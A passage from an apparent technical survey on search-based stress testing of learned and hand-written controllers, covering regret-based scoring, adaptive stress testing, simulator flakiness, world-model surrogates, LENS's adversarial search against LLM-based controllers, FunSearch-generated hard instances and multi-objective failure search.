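| Fast but lossy link | 6 | 96 | 90 | 94% |

A search for the lowest performance selects the outage, where no controller could have done much better. Raw performance is one point higher on the lossy link, which is the only one of the three instances that reveals a problem worth fixing.

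Regret makes the lossy link the clear winner. Write J(π, x) for the expected total reward of policy π on instance x, c for the controller under test, and Π for the set of policies to compare it with. Then

R(x) = [the maximum of J(π, x) over all π in Π] − J(c, x)

The last column of the table divides regret by the best reference's performance. Ahmed and colleagues use this kind of ratio in AdvNet because it lets them compare networks of very different speeds. But it moves the outage above the clean link in the ranking, and the ratio would be 90% on a still worse outage where the controller scores 0.1 and the reference 1.

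*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that scores network conditions by the controller's regret. The outer level of its search proposes conditions using a reinforcement-learning program, whereas CC-Fuzz used a genetic algorithm. The inner level runs a portfolio of reference policies under the same conditions and keeps the best result. Regret is the difference between that result and the controller's own, and it goes back to the outer level as the score.

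They tested three learned controllers, each with its own references:

- Sage controls congestion. Its references are BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, a variant of Reno. Each controller runs in a separate emulated network, and REGUARD applies every change of bandwidth, delay or loss to all of them at the same moment. The reward combines throughput, delay and loss with weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.
- Pensieve picks the quality of each successive chunk of a streamed video from six levels. Its reference is an oracle that tries every sequence of choices for the next K chunks against the bandwidth that will actually occur. That takes 6^K trials, which is manageable for small K, whereas a full session of 48 chunks would take 6^48.
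- Park assigns incoming jobs to ten servers of different speeds. Its references are three simple rules: choose the server that will finish the job soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one.

REGUARD found the largest average gap in all three cases:

| Controller | Measure | REGUARD | Strongest alternative | Ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Logarithm (base 10) of the gap in viewing quality | 4.84 | 4.00 (random sampling) | 1.09 |
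| Sage | Performance lost | 63.8% | 40.7% (random sampling) | 1.7% |
| Park | Extra completion time | 43.5% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' search) | 0.3% |

Pensieve's figures are logarithms, so the gap REGUARD found is about seven times the one found by random sampling. Random sampling was the strongest alternative for two of the three controllers, ahead of three methods that steer their tests. On Pensieve those three methods scored between 1.19 and 1.29, barely above ordinary conditions on this scale. Evidently, steering tests toward the wrong target can work less well than sampling at random. The comparison favours REGUARD, because it was the only method that optimised the exact score used to rank them. No test paired REGUARD's search program with a raw-cost score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the regret score and how much from the search program.

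AdvNet also maximises the gap between a reference and its target, again because a search on raw performance could produce a link that carries no traffic. Hè and colleagues mistakenly group it with searches that minimise raw reward.

Individual failures are easier to judge than averages. Sage and Park each missed a better option that a simple rule took. When the bandwidth fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its congestion window from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier size. BBR also cut its window, but recovered half of it within 50 milliseconds. Under the conditions REGUARD found, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% ordinarily, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of Park's decisions.

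Pensieve's result is less convincing. Its most common fault was requesting higher quality than a poor connection could carry, which is a real weakness. But the largest mismatch came at 0.001 megabits per second, where Pensieve chose the top quality and the oracle the lowest. At that speed, a four-second chunk of video takes 20 minutes to download at the lowest quality and nearly five hours at the highest, and no viewer would wait for either. The reward deducts 4.3 points per second of stalling with no upper limit, so this one choice would lower Pensieve's reward by about 69,000 points, enough to account for a gap of the size in the table. Regret screens out an outage only if the outage hurts every policy about equally. Here a tester would also need a validity constraint, such as a minimum bandwidth.

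### Choosing what to compare with

A weak reference portfolio hides failures. If a link could carry 90 units, but the controller and every policy in the portfolio achieve only 10, the measured regret is zero. Adding a policy can raise the measured regret but never lower it, so a diverse portfolio is worth the extra runs. When Ahmed and colleagues compared 17 Linux controllers with one another, weighting throughput and delay equally, only 6 of the 16 possible references exposed a large weakness in BBR.

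A reference can also be too strong. Pensieve's oracle uses future bandwidth data that Pensieve doesn't have, so part of the gap between them comes from that missing information. Comparing a congestion controller with the full capacity of its link has the same problem, because no sender can use a sudden increase in capacity before detecting it. Real controllers are safer references because they reach their performance without information about the future.

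Sometimes the best reference is the same system in a different setup. Multipath TCP sends data over two connections at once, say Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and its designers intended that adding a second path would never make performance worse. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compared each version of it on two links with the same version on one. All four versions in Linux did worse with two links on at least one network, and the version they examined most closely lost 85.5% of its throughput when they added the second link.

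In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied a similar technique to aviation. They compared prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They ran two simulators in parallel and searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not.

### Looking for the most probable failure

Regret does not account for how often an instance occurs. Lee and colleagues argue that this matters because testers who can choose any disturbance can almost always cause a failure, for example by having an oncoming driver swerve across the road at the last moment. They instead look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. They maximise p(x) over all x on which the system fails, where p(x) is the probability of the disturbances in x, or their probability density if they are continuous.

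Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much error enters the car's sensors. It receives the following rewards:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (the final distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without a collision
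- −log(1 + M) at every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one in units of its usual variation. The step penalties in the reported solutions total at most 161, so any of these collisions scores better than a miss. Nearer misses score better than farther ones, which guides the search toward a collision in a way that a pass-or-fail score can't. Among collisions, those that need the least unusual behaviour score best.

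In one set-up, a pedestrian started four metres from the middle of the car's lane and walked toward it. The best collision scored −1.7, which means the pedestrian behaved almost normally. The car ignored people until they stepped into the road, and by then it had too little time to brake. In another set-up, the pedestrian started two metres closer and had to turn toward the car to get hit, and the best score was −62. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for that collision, and for the one in a third set-up with two pedestrians, and note that such results do not help anyone improve the car. They had counted any collision as a failure, but suggest counting only those for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal rule for assigning blame.

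Their penalty also differs from a true log-likelihood in a way that can change which failure the search selects. They assumed that disturbances follow a normal distribution, under which an action at distance M has a log-probability that falls by M²/2. One violent swerve with M = 10 then lowers the log-probability by 50, while ten mild deviations with M = 1 lower it by 5 in total. The penalty −log(1 + M) instead subtracts 2.4 for the swerve and 6.9 for the ten deviations, so the search would choose the swerve even though it is far less probable under the pedestrian model. That model is also crude, since its pedestrians on average hold their course whatever the car does, so the most probable failure under the model may not be the most probable in reality.

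The most severe crash may be very unlikely and the most common one minor, so some scores combine severity and likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that depends on both. Corso and colleagues give a general form in which the search minimises c(x) − λp(x), where c(x) is low for dangerous runs and the tester sets λ, the weight on likelihood. If λ is too large, the search returns ordinary runs in which nothing goes wrong, and if it is too small, likelihood has almost no influence.

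### Runs that do not repeat

A score is useful only if it reflects the instance, but driving simulators often give the same instance different scores on different runs. Amini and colleagues ran random tests repeatedly in five set-ups, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up, 4% to 68% of tests varied notably in score, and 1% to 74% passed on some runs and failed on others. In one CARLA test, the car drove normally on the first run, but on the fifth it veered off the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building.

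Results can vary between runs because of the simulator rather than the driving program. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran a learned driver with fixed weights and controlled randomness ten times on each of 128 CARLA scenarios. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. At one four-way junction, depending on the run, the car got through safely, hit another car, got stuck, or got stuck and then hit several vehicles. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, always gave consistent results.

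The tester has to decide how to combine several runs into one score. Amini and colleagues kept the most dangerous run of each test, and a random search that did this found between 12 and 888 more failures than one that ran each test once. This rule takes more runs and favours erratic instances, so it also picks up cases like the car that hit the building. During their searches, Ahmed and colleagues used the median, which a single freak run cannot shift. But a real crash that happens in one run out of ten doesn't shift the median either. The tester should count that crash if the randomness belongs to the world, as with a gust of wind, but not if it comes from a fault in the simulator, and the score alone doesn't show which it was.

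### Faults in the simulator

Rerunning a test does not help when the simulator is wrong in the same way every time. Osikowicz and colleagues found a CARLA scenario in which a software bug let the car pass straight through a street barrier. A search can exploit such a bug because the result is scored like any other failure or success.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared one lane-keeping program on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them but not in the third. Their search method, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators and gives it a score from each, along with a measure of how far the two disagree. It ranks roads by dominance, meaning that one road beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Roads that look dangerous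 in only one simulator therefore tend to lose to roads that look dangerous in both.

Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure as valid if it appeared in all three simulators. By that standard, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% from searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%, so most of the improvement came simply from using a second simulator. The standard discards a real failure if only the most accurate simulator reproduces it. Simulators that share a mistaken assumption will also agree on a wrong result.

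Worst cases found in simulation can also be checked on real equipment. Matinnejad and colleagues reran theirs with the controller on its actual hardware and found discrepancies between their model of the environment and the real world.

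## Surrogate models, learned searchers and evolved programs

A genetic algorithm like the one in CC-Fuzz runs the system on every candidate. This is slow in a driving simulator, where one run takes from tens of seconds to minutes (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023, *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*). At 30 seconds a run, 100 generations of 500 instances would take about 17 days on one machine.

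Some searches work on a single instance instead of a pool. Hill climbing changes the instance slightly and keeps the change only if the score rises. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that lower the score, so it can leave an instance that no small change improves. It accepts these changes less often as the search goes on. Both methods need a run for every change they try. Testers mostly use them as baselines or combine them with a method that reduces the number of runs.

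### Predicting which tests will fail

A surrogate, such as the failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues used on their falling robot, saves runs by learning from past results to predict new ones. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes INDAGO, a later tool in which Biagiola and Tonella added a search. A small neural network learns from the system's training log which starting conditions led to failure. A hill climber or a genetic algorithm then searches for conditions that the network rates as likely to cause failure, without simulating any of them.

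INDAGO's network learns only from the starting conditions and the final outcome, although the log usually records every step in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use those steps to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop. Their surrogate, DreamTest, plays out each candidate test inside this model:

1. The model turns the instance into a starting state.
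2. It predicts what the system under test will do, and from that the next state. The real system does not run at all, because the world model contains an imitation of it.
3. At each step t, it also predicts the probability d_t that the episode ends there, and the probability y_t that an episode ending there is a failure.
4. The episode stops when it has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

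The score of one such episode is

Σ_t w_t · y_t, where w_t = d_t · (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) … (1 − d_{t−1})

The weight w_t is the probability that the episode reaches step t and ends there. Suppose an episode has three steps, with d = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and y = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.405 = 0.785. DreamTest averages this score over several episodes, which differ because the model is partly random.

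Xu and colleagues tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning:

- In Parking, 24 numbers set the target slot, the car's starting position and which slots are occupied. The controller fails if it hits something or does not park.
- In Humanoid, 47 numbers set the starting state of a simulated body's joints. The controller fails if the body falls within 300 steps.
- In DonkeyCar, 24 numbers describe a track made of twelve elements. The controller drives by camera and fails if it leaves the road.

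A training log is a flawed source of data because it records the failures of a controller that was still learning. When Xu and colleagues reran logged instances with the finished controllers, the outcome changed for 2% of them in Parking, 8% in Humanoid and 10% in DonkeyCar. More than half of the logged failures in Parking no longer occurred, even though few of its outcomes changed overall.

Each method could submit 50 instances to the real simulator. Xu and colleagues counted only new failures, leaving out any that matched a logged failure to four decimal places. They combined DreamTest with three ways of searching. Ranking generates 3,000 random candidates and submits those with the highest scores, while the genetic algorithm and the hill climber start from logged failures and modify them. The averages below come from ten repetitions, with ten world models pooled in each:

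| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| DreamTest, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| Best result with any other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

DreamTest's lead over the best other surrogate was statistically significant on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid. Fifty random tests found fewer than one new failure on Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on Humanoid. The DonkeyCar figure is surprisingly low, since the finished controller failed on 12.8% of the tracks in its log. The log probably contains harder tracks than the random generator usually produces.

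### How an accurate surrogate can trap a search

The genetic algorithm did poorly on DonkeyCar because it used most of its test budget to resubmit its own starting points. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tests failed, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats of failures in the log. The few new failures were also much alike. When Xu and colleagues grouped failures by how the car left the road, the genetic algorithm covered about one group per run, while ranking covered nearly five.

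They suggest that the surrogate was too accurate for this kind of search. It correctly gave high scores to the area around a known bad track, where small mutations kept producing the same crash, and the search stayed there. A cruder surrogate gives noisier scores, which can push the search somewhere else. The evidence for this is thin. Two cruder surrogates found more new failures with the same genetic algorithm (5.5 and 6.7, against 3.8), but those differences could easily be chance, unlike the difference between 3.8 and the 12.2 from ranking. A tester could block the search from resubmitting logged failures, but it could still submit near-copies.

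### What the world model adds

Playing out the episode matters most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. Xu and colleagues measured how well each surrogate ranked instances by risk, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about the failure rate. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest scored 0.39, but the score fell to 0.18 when the same trained network was used to score instances directly, without playing out the episode. On Humanoid, the same change made almost no difference (0.21 against 0.205), probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the body falls.

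The simulated episodes do not have to be very accurate. After 30 steps, the predicted states on Humanoid and DonkeyCar were only 8% to 9% closer to the true states than the average of all training episodes was. In some DonkeyCar episodes, the simulated car kept driving past the point where the actual crash happened. Such errors lower the scores, but the search uses only their order, which can stay the same.

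Even so, fewer than half of the 50 tests that DreamTest selected found a new failure, whichever search method it used. The highest average was 21.5, on Humanoid. A test that finds nothing new wastes only one run. A missed failure is more serious, because if the surrogate wrongly rates an instance as safe, the tester never runs it and so never discovers the mistake. The risk is greatest for kinds of failure that the log does not contain. DreamTest remained the best of the surrogates on instances outside the range of its training data, such as unusually winding tracks, but the failures there were of a familiar kind.

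This saves a lot of time. Training one world model took between 20 minutes and an hour, and training the full set took ten times as long. Ranking 3,000 candidates then took about 30 seconds, whereas simulating them all at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. Hill climbing on DonkeyCar was an exception. It took 30 to 40 hours because many of its starting tracks were barely valid and it kept failing to find a valid track nearby.

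The method also needs a log. Training a controller by reinforcement learning already produces one, but for a hand-written controller such as BBR, a tester would first have to run the controller to generate one.

### Learning which edits do damage

A genetic algorithm stores only the instances in its pool. If doubling one demand on a network worsens the controller's performance, the algorithm keeps that instance but learns nothing about doubling demands in general. Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS, a search program that does learn about edits in general. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes an instance and proposes an edit.

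The main target was LMTE, the traffic controller that scored above 99.5% on held-out demands. For each pair of sites, LMTE splits the traffic among several routes. It passes an encoded description of the network and its recent traffic to a language model, then converts the output into shares for each route. LENS starts from a valid table of demands and changes several demands at a time. After each edit, it runs LMTE and an optimal solver, and the reward is the regret R(x), the extra traffic that the optimal solution would have carried. LENS stores each edit with its result and trains on these records repeatedly, which helps because each reward requires a call to a language model.

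Reinforcement learning alone tended to find the rough shape of a bad instance but not the exact values. Each edit changes many demands at once, so improving one can spoil another, and the reward does not show which change was responsible. LENS therefore works in stages. After a first search, it replaces each demand in turn with M other valid values, leaves the rest alone, and computes

importance of demand i = R(x) − the average regret over the M replacements

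Suppose the regret is 40, and four replacements for one demand change it to 10, 15, 15 and 20. Their average is 15, so the demand's importance is 40 − 15 = 25, and LENS freezes it. If the replacements for another demand give 38, 39, 41 and 42, its importance is zero, and the search can keep changing it. LENS then searches again over the demands still free, and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

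With the same search budget, the staged version found regrets 1.5 to 11 times as large as reinforcement learning alone did. The importance measure fails when either of two heavy demands is enough to overload a link. Replacing just one then changes nothing, so both appear unimportant and a later edit may remove both.

LENS can also keep its instances within limits that the tester sets. After each edit, it replaces the instance with the nearest one that satisfies those limits. For example, if at most k demands may be above zero, it keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

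Without these limits, LENS found demands on which LMTE carried less traffic than the optimal solution, by 57.51% of the network's total link capacity. Alizadeh and colleagues then required that no single demand, and no total, exceed the largest in LMTE's training data, and the gap fell to 15.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the original gap depended on heavier traffic than LMTE had trained on. The remaining 15.4% is a serious weakness in a controller with such a high test score, although the limits restrict only the amount of traffic and not its pattern.

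The second target, LLMCoSolver, is a language model they fine-tuned to choose which jobs to run on a cluster of 200 graphics processors. Each job needs between 1 and 40 processors and adds a certain amount to throughput. On the test set, the model never fell more than 4 units of throughput short of the optimum. LENS found instances close to the training data where the model fell more than 100 units short.

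### What LENS was compared with

On LMTE with the limits in place, LENS found a gap 2.8 times as large as the best of its black-box competitors did, and on LLMCoSolver the gap was 2.3 times as large. Those competitors were random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing. Alizadeh and colleagues did not include a genetic algorithm, so the results don't show whether a learned searcher beats an evolutionary one. Much of the advantage also seems to come from freezing the important fields, which a genetic algorithm could do too.

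They also ran LENS on demand pinning, a hand-written rule that sends small demands along the shortest route and optimises the rest. The existing analyser MetaOpt can prove the worst case for this rule. LENS was slower than MetaOpt but found an equally large gap, so its instance was a true worst case, at least for this rule. The gap was 7.3 times that found by the best black-box competitor.

Reinforcement learning can also seed an evolutionary search. Humeniuk and colleagues trained a policy to generate mazes for a four-legged robot and roads for a lane-keeping program. They rewarded it using simple rules about what makes a test hard, so training needed no simulator runs. The policy then supplied part of the first population of a genetic algorithm, which ran the actual tests. By their measure, the resulting test suites were 20% more effective for the robot and 12% more effective for the car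 than those of a standard genetic algorithm. The approach also found 23.6% more lane-keeping failures than AmbieGen and 83.2% more than Frenetic, two earlier tools.

### Evolving programs that write instances

Another way to handle a large space is to search over short programs that generate instances. FunSearch, a method from Google DeepMind, does this with a language model. It keeps a database of programs and their scores, and prompts the model with one or more of them to write a similar program with some lines changed. It then runs the new program, scores the output and adds the program to the database. The language model makes the mutations because random changes to a program's text would mostly produce code that does not run.

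Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, used FunSearch to look for bad inputs to four well-known algorithms. They then simplified the best programs by hand and tried to prove something about them, an approach they call Co-FunSearch, short for collaborative FunSearch. The four problems are:

- **Knapsack.** Each item has a weight and a profit. The Nemhauser-Ullmann algorithm adds items one at a time and lists the selections that no other selection beats, where beating means being at least as light and as profitable, and better on one count. The score is the length of the longest list along the way divided by the length of the final one, so a high score means a great deal of work for a short answer.
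- **Bin packing.** The Best Fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The items arrive in random order. The score is the average number of bins over 10,000 shuffles, divided by the smallest number possible.
- **k-median.** The task is to sort points into clusters at every level of detail, where each coarser level merges two clusters of the finer one. The score compares the best such hierarchy with the best clusters that ignore the merging rule, at the level where the hierarchy does worst.
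- **Gasoline.** In Nikoleit (2025), *Using LLMs To Construct Adversarial Instances in Combinatorial Optimization*, the illustration is a cookie factory that uses set amounts of flour and sugar each day and can choose the order of its deliveries. The aim is to need as little storage as possible. The score divides the storage needed under a heuristic called iterative rounding by the minimum.

A higher score means a worse input. The search results are the best of 30 trials, and n is the number of items:

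| Problem | Previous record | Local search | FunSearch | Co-FunSearch | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | n^O(√n) | O(2^n) |
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| k-median | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | none known |

Local search here means a form of hill climbing on lists of numbers, with three minutes per trial. As with LENS, the comparison did not include a genetic algorithm.

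### From a list of numbers to a proof

On bin packing, local search scored 1.478, very close to FunSearch's 1.497. That was good enough for a tester who only wanted one bad input. But the instance local search found was a list of 13 sizes from 0.003 to 0.540 with no visible pattern, so it proved nothing about longer lists.

FunSearch's instance had seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. Nikoleit and colleagues reduced it to a single line of code that produces *a* items of size 1/*a* and *b* items of size 1/*b*. Unlike the fixed list, this code gives an instance for every choice of *a* and *b*, so they could vary the two numbers. The score rose when both were large and had no common factor.

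That led to the final version, which has bins of capacity m(m + 1), m items of size m + 1, and m + 1 items of size m. With m = 6, there are six items of size 7 and seven of size 6, and the bins hold 42. Two bins are enough, because 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 both equal 42. But no mixture of sixes and sevens adds up to exactly 42. Since the items fill two bins completely, any bin with both sizes wastes space and forces a third. After shuffling, Best Fit almost always mixes the sizes in its first bin. Nikoleit shows that it avoids this with probability at most 2/(m + 2), which makes the expected ratio at least

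3/2 − 1/(m + 2)

This approaches 1.5 as m grows. The thesis also cites an upper limit of 1.5, which would make the true value exactly 1.5, but the later paper claims only that it lies between 1.5 and 1.7.

Short programs also tend to produce regular instances, and a proof needs that regularity. When the starting program was a bare list of numbers, the language model mostly changed the numbers. Starting instead from a program with a loop led to higher scores in the long run.

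### When the highest score was not the most useful

The knapsack result shows that an instance's score can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The first FunSearch run had a bug that undercounted some of the lists. Its best program had a true score of only about 5.8, but Nikoleit and his co-workers simplified and generalised it into a family of instances whose score grows faster than any fixed power of n. This disproved the hope that the algorithm's running time is always reasonable relative to the length of its input and output. After they fixed the bug, a new run reached 646. Simplifying that program by hand raised its score to about 75 million, but it did not lead them to a theorem.

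Nikoleit then improved the result with an idea that did not come from FunSearch. The method starts with a five-item instance whose list shrinks from 12 selections to 10, a score of 1.2. It adds a copy with every weight and profit multiplied by a number so large that choices in one copy cannot affect those in the other. The list lengths multiply, giving 144 and 100. With k copies the score is at least 1.2^k, so 50 items give 6.2. The score therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.037 per item. FunSearch, hand-tuning and local search together then found a better starting instance, which raised the factor to 1.509. For the running time itself, where the algorithm can treat selections with equal weight and profit as one, the factor is 1.06.

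For k-median, people again simplified the program and supplied the proof. Their instance has one extremely heavy point, a lighter point near it, and other points farther away. At the finest level, the best merger joins the heavy point to its neighbour. At the level with two clusters, leaving the heavy point on its own is much better. A hierarchy cannot do both, so it must do badly at one of these levels. By balancing the two losses, Nikoleit and colleagues proved a ratio that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618.

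The gasoline result has weaker support. Individual instances disprove the conjecture that iterative rounding never needs more than twice the minimum storage when there are two or more ingredients. The scores seem to climb toward 4, 6 and 8 for two, three and four ingredients, but nobody has proved this. The table also overstates the benefit of hand-tuning, because FunSearch's 3.05 is for two ingredients and the 4.65 is for three. The best score for two ingredients was 3.68.

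Nikoleit counts 14 attempts, four of which led to new results. On one of the clustering problems where FunSearch failed, local search improved the known record slightly more than FunSearch did. The language models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, so the success rate and the amount of human work are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Choosing a method

If a run takes a fraction of a second and the instance is a short list of numbers, hill climbing from several starting points is worth trying first. It takes a few lines of code and came within 2% of FunSearch on bin packing. A genetic algorithm makes more sense when good instances have parts that can be recombined, or when a search from one starting point is likely to get stuck.

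A surrogate is useful when runs are slow and a log of earlier runs already exists. Ranking random candidates with it is a sensible first step because this takes the least computation and avoids repeating known failures. On Parking, though, hill climbing from known failures found more than twice as many new failures as ranking did, so a tester with 50 runs available might reasonably split them between the two methods.

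A learned searcher suits instances with many interacting fields, such as a table of traffic demands, if the tester can do enough runs to train it. A genetic algorithm with the same freezing step would be reasonable to try first.

Evolved programs are most useful when the algorithm accepts inputs of any size and the aim is to learn why it fails. All four of Nikoleit and colleagues' targets came from precisely defined mathematical problems, and three were scored against an exact optimum. A controller that reacts to noisy conditions may fail in ways that no short program describes, and a search over plain lists of numbers is a safer way to find those failures.

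## Searching for many different failures

A controller can have several unrelated faults, but an evolutionary search tends to find one of them over and over, because a slightly altered crash scenario usually leads to the same crash. Both CC-Fuzz and the genetic algorithm in DreamTest had this problem. An engineer might watch 200 recordings of a car that doesn't brake for vehicles cutting in and never learn that it also changes lanes without enough room.

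Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, counted unique failures separately from the total. They compared two tools that keep mutating earlier tests, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, with their own tool, AIProbe, which does not evolve its tests at all. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every variable into equal intervals and draws from each interval, so that the tests spread evenly. The table gives unique failures out of all failures for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes:

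| Tool | ACAS Xu | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 9 of 183 | 3,125 of 12,000 |
| CureFuzz | 17 of 268 | 1,377 of 1,492 |
| AIProbe | 54 of 54 | 7,277 of 7,992 |

About 95% of MDPFuzz's failures on ACAS Xu were repeats. AIProbe found more unique failures with 10,000 tests than either of the others did with many more tests. But the size of its lead on ACAS Xu is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere reports 263 errors by the same controller in 10,000 tests.

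Unique failures are not always useful, because the task itself may be impossible. In another test, a controller had to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and CureFuzz found about 214,000 unique failures, compared with AIProbe's 6,800. Mehta and colleagues also ran a planner on each of AIProbe's tasks. It found no safe route in any task that the controller failed, so none of those failures was the controller's fault. They did not report the same check for CureFuzz, so its count may also consist largely of impossible tasks.

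### Several scores at once

One way to keep a search from narrowing is to give it more than one score. NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, does this without adding the scores together. It relies on dominance, the rule that MultiSim used to rank roads. Suppose a tester wants roads that make a car stray from its lane, and also wants roads unlike a reference road already tested:

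| Road (illustrative) | Greatest distance from lane centre | Difference from the reference road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 m | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 m | 0.6 |
| C | 1.4 m | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 m | 0.9 |

Road B beats C on both scores, so it dominates C. No road dominates A, B or D, so NSGA-II puts those three in the first front. It then sets them aside and sorts the rest, which puts C in the second front. If the next generation has room for three roads, A, B and D survive. A search on distance alone would have kept A, B and C and lost D, the most unusual road.

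If there is room for only two roads, NSGA-II keeps the most isolated ones from the first front. It measures isolation by the crowding distance, which is the gap between a road's two neighbours on each score, divided by the range of that score and summed over the scores. Roads at the ends of the front get an infinite crowding distance, so A and D survive. If failure means straying more than a metre, this selection drops two failures, B and C, and keeps a road on which the car did not fail. Testers therefore usually save every failure in a separate archive as soon as they find it.

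Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems*, tested whether adding the second score, for difference, made the tests less severe. They ran their tool AmbieGen in three versions: random generation, a genetic algorithm that scored only severity, and NSGA-II, which scored both severity and difference. All three used simplified models of the systems to save time. One task was to arrange obstacles so that a robot had to take a long route across a room. The longest routes averaged 159 metres with random generation, 278 with severity alone and 252 with both scores. For a lane-keeping car and a thermostat, the second score did not significantly affect severity, and both genetic algorithms beat random generation. NSGA-II gave more varied tests in all three cases, but the comparison favoured it somewhat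 because it used the whole final front of NSGA-II and only the ten most severe tests from the other genetic algorithm, which were likely to be similar.

Several scores can also describe different parts of one failure. Working with the automotive company IEE, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) tested an automatic emergency brake in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*. They looked for runs in which the system detected a pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, the pedestrian came within 50 centimetres of the car's field of view, and the car still hit them at over 30 kilometres per hour. The certainty, distance and impact speed were separate scores for NSGA-II. Nine variables described each test, including the shape of the road, the fog, and the pedestrian's starting point and direction.

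After every five generations, the search trained a decision tree on all the tests so far. The tree split the tests by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian moved faster than 7.2 kilometres per hour, to isolate groups in which most tests were failures. In one early tree, 21% of all 1,200 tests were failures, compared with 69% of those with fast pedestrians moving within a certain range of directions on wide curves. The search then continued inside such regions, and the next tree refined them.

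Over fifteen 24-hour runs, this method found 731 distinct failures, compared with 411 for plain NSGA-II. Failures counted as distinct if their input values differed noticeably, so the extra ones were not necessarily of new kinds. The regions were probably more useful to the engineers. Early results did not show curved roads as dangerous, which surprised the team. The cause was an error in the sensor output that had led them to label some collisions as harmless.

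Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used MOSA, a variant of NSGA-II, in their tool STARLA. They chose it because they wanted tests that were extreme on at least one score, whereas NSGA-II looks for a spread of compromises between scores. MOSA gives top rank to the best instance on each score and archives every instance that passes a threshold on any of them. The three scores favour low reward, a high probability of failure according to a learned predictor, and near-ties between the controller's two preferred actions.

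In STARLA, an instance is a whole episode, written as a list of states and actions. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where the controller gives each possible action about the same value in both. This can produce an episode that the controller would never produce itself. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore replayed each episode after the search. When the controller chose an action other than the recorded one, they showed it the recorded state instead of the actual one, and they discarded the episode if it still chose a different action. Some of the remaining failures therefore depend on a small change in what the controller observes.

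On Cart-Pole, where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track, STARLA found 2,367 failing episodes and random testing found 1,789, each with a budget of 5,441 episodes. On Mountain Car, where a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. STARLA also needs random episodes to start from, and including them in the budget reduced its lead from 32% to 25% on Cart-Pole and from 19% to 11% on Mountain Car. These counts are weak evidence of how varied the failures were.

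### Moving away from earlier tests

A search can also keep a record of its past tests and start again somewhere far from all of them. In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, used this method on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. A test gives each surrounding vehicle a sequence of manoeuvres, such as changing lane or slowing down. The score is the safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop

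where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop comfortably. The search tries to make the smallest δ of the run as low as possible. Crossover swaps a whole vehicle between two tests, and mutation changes a single manoeuvre.

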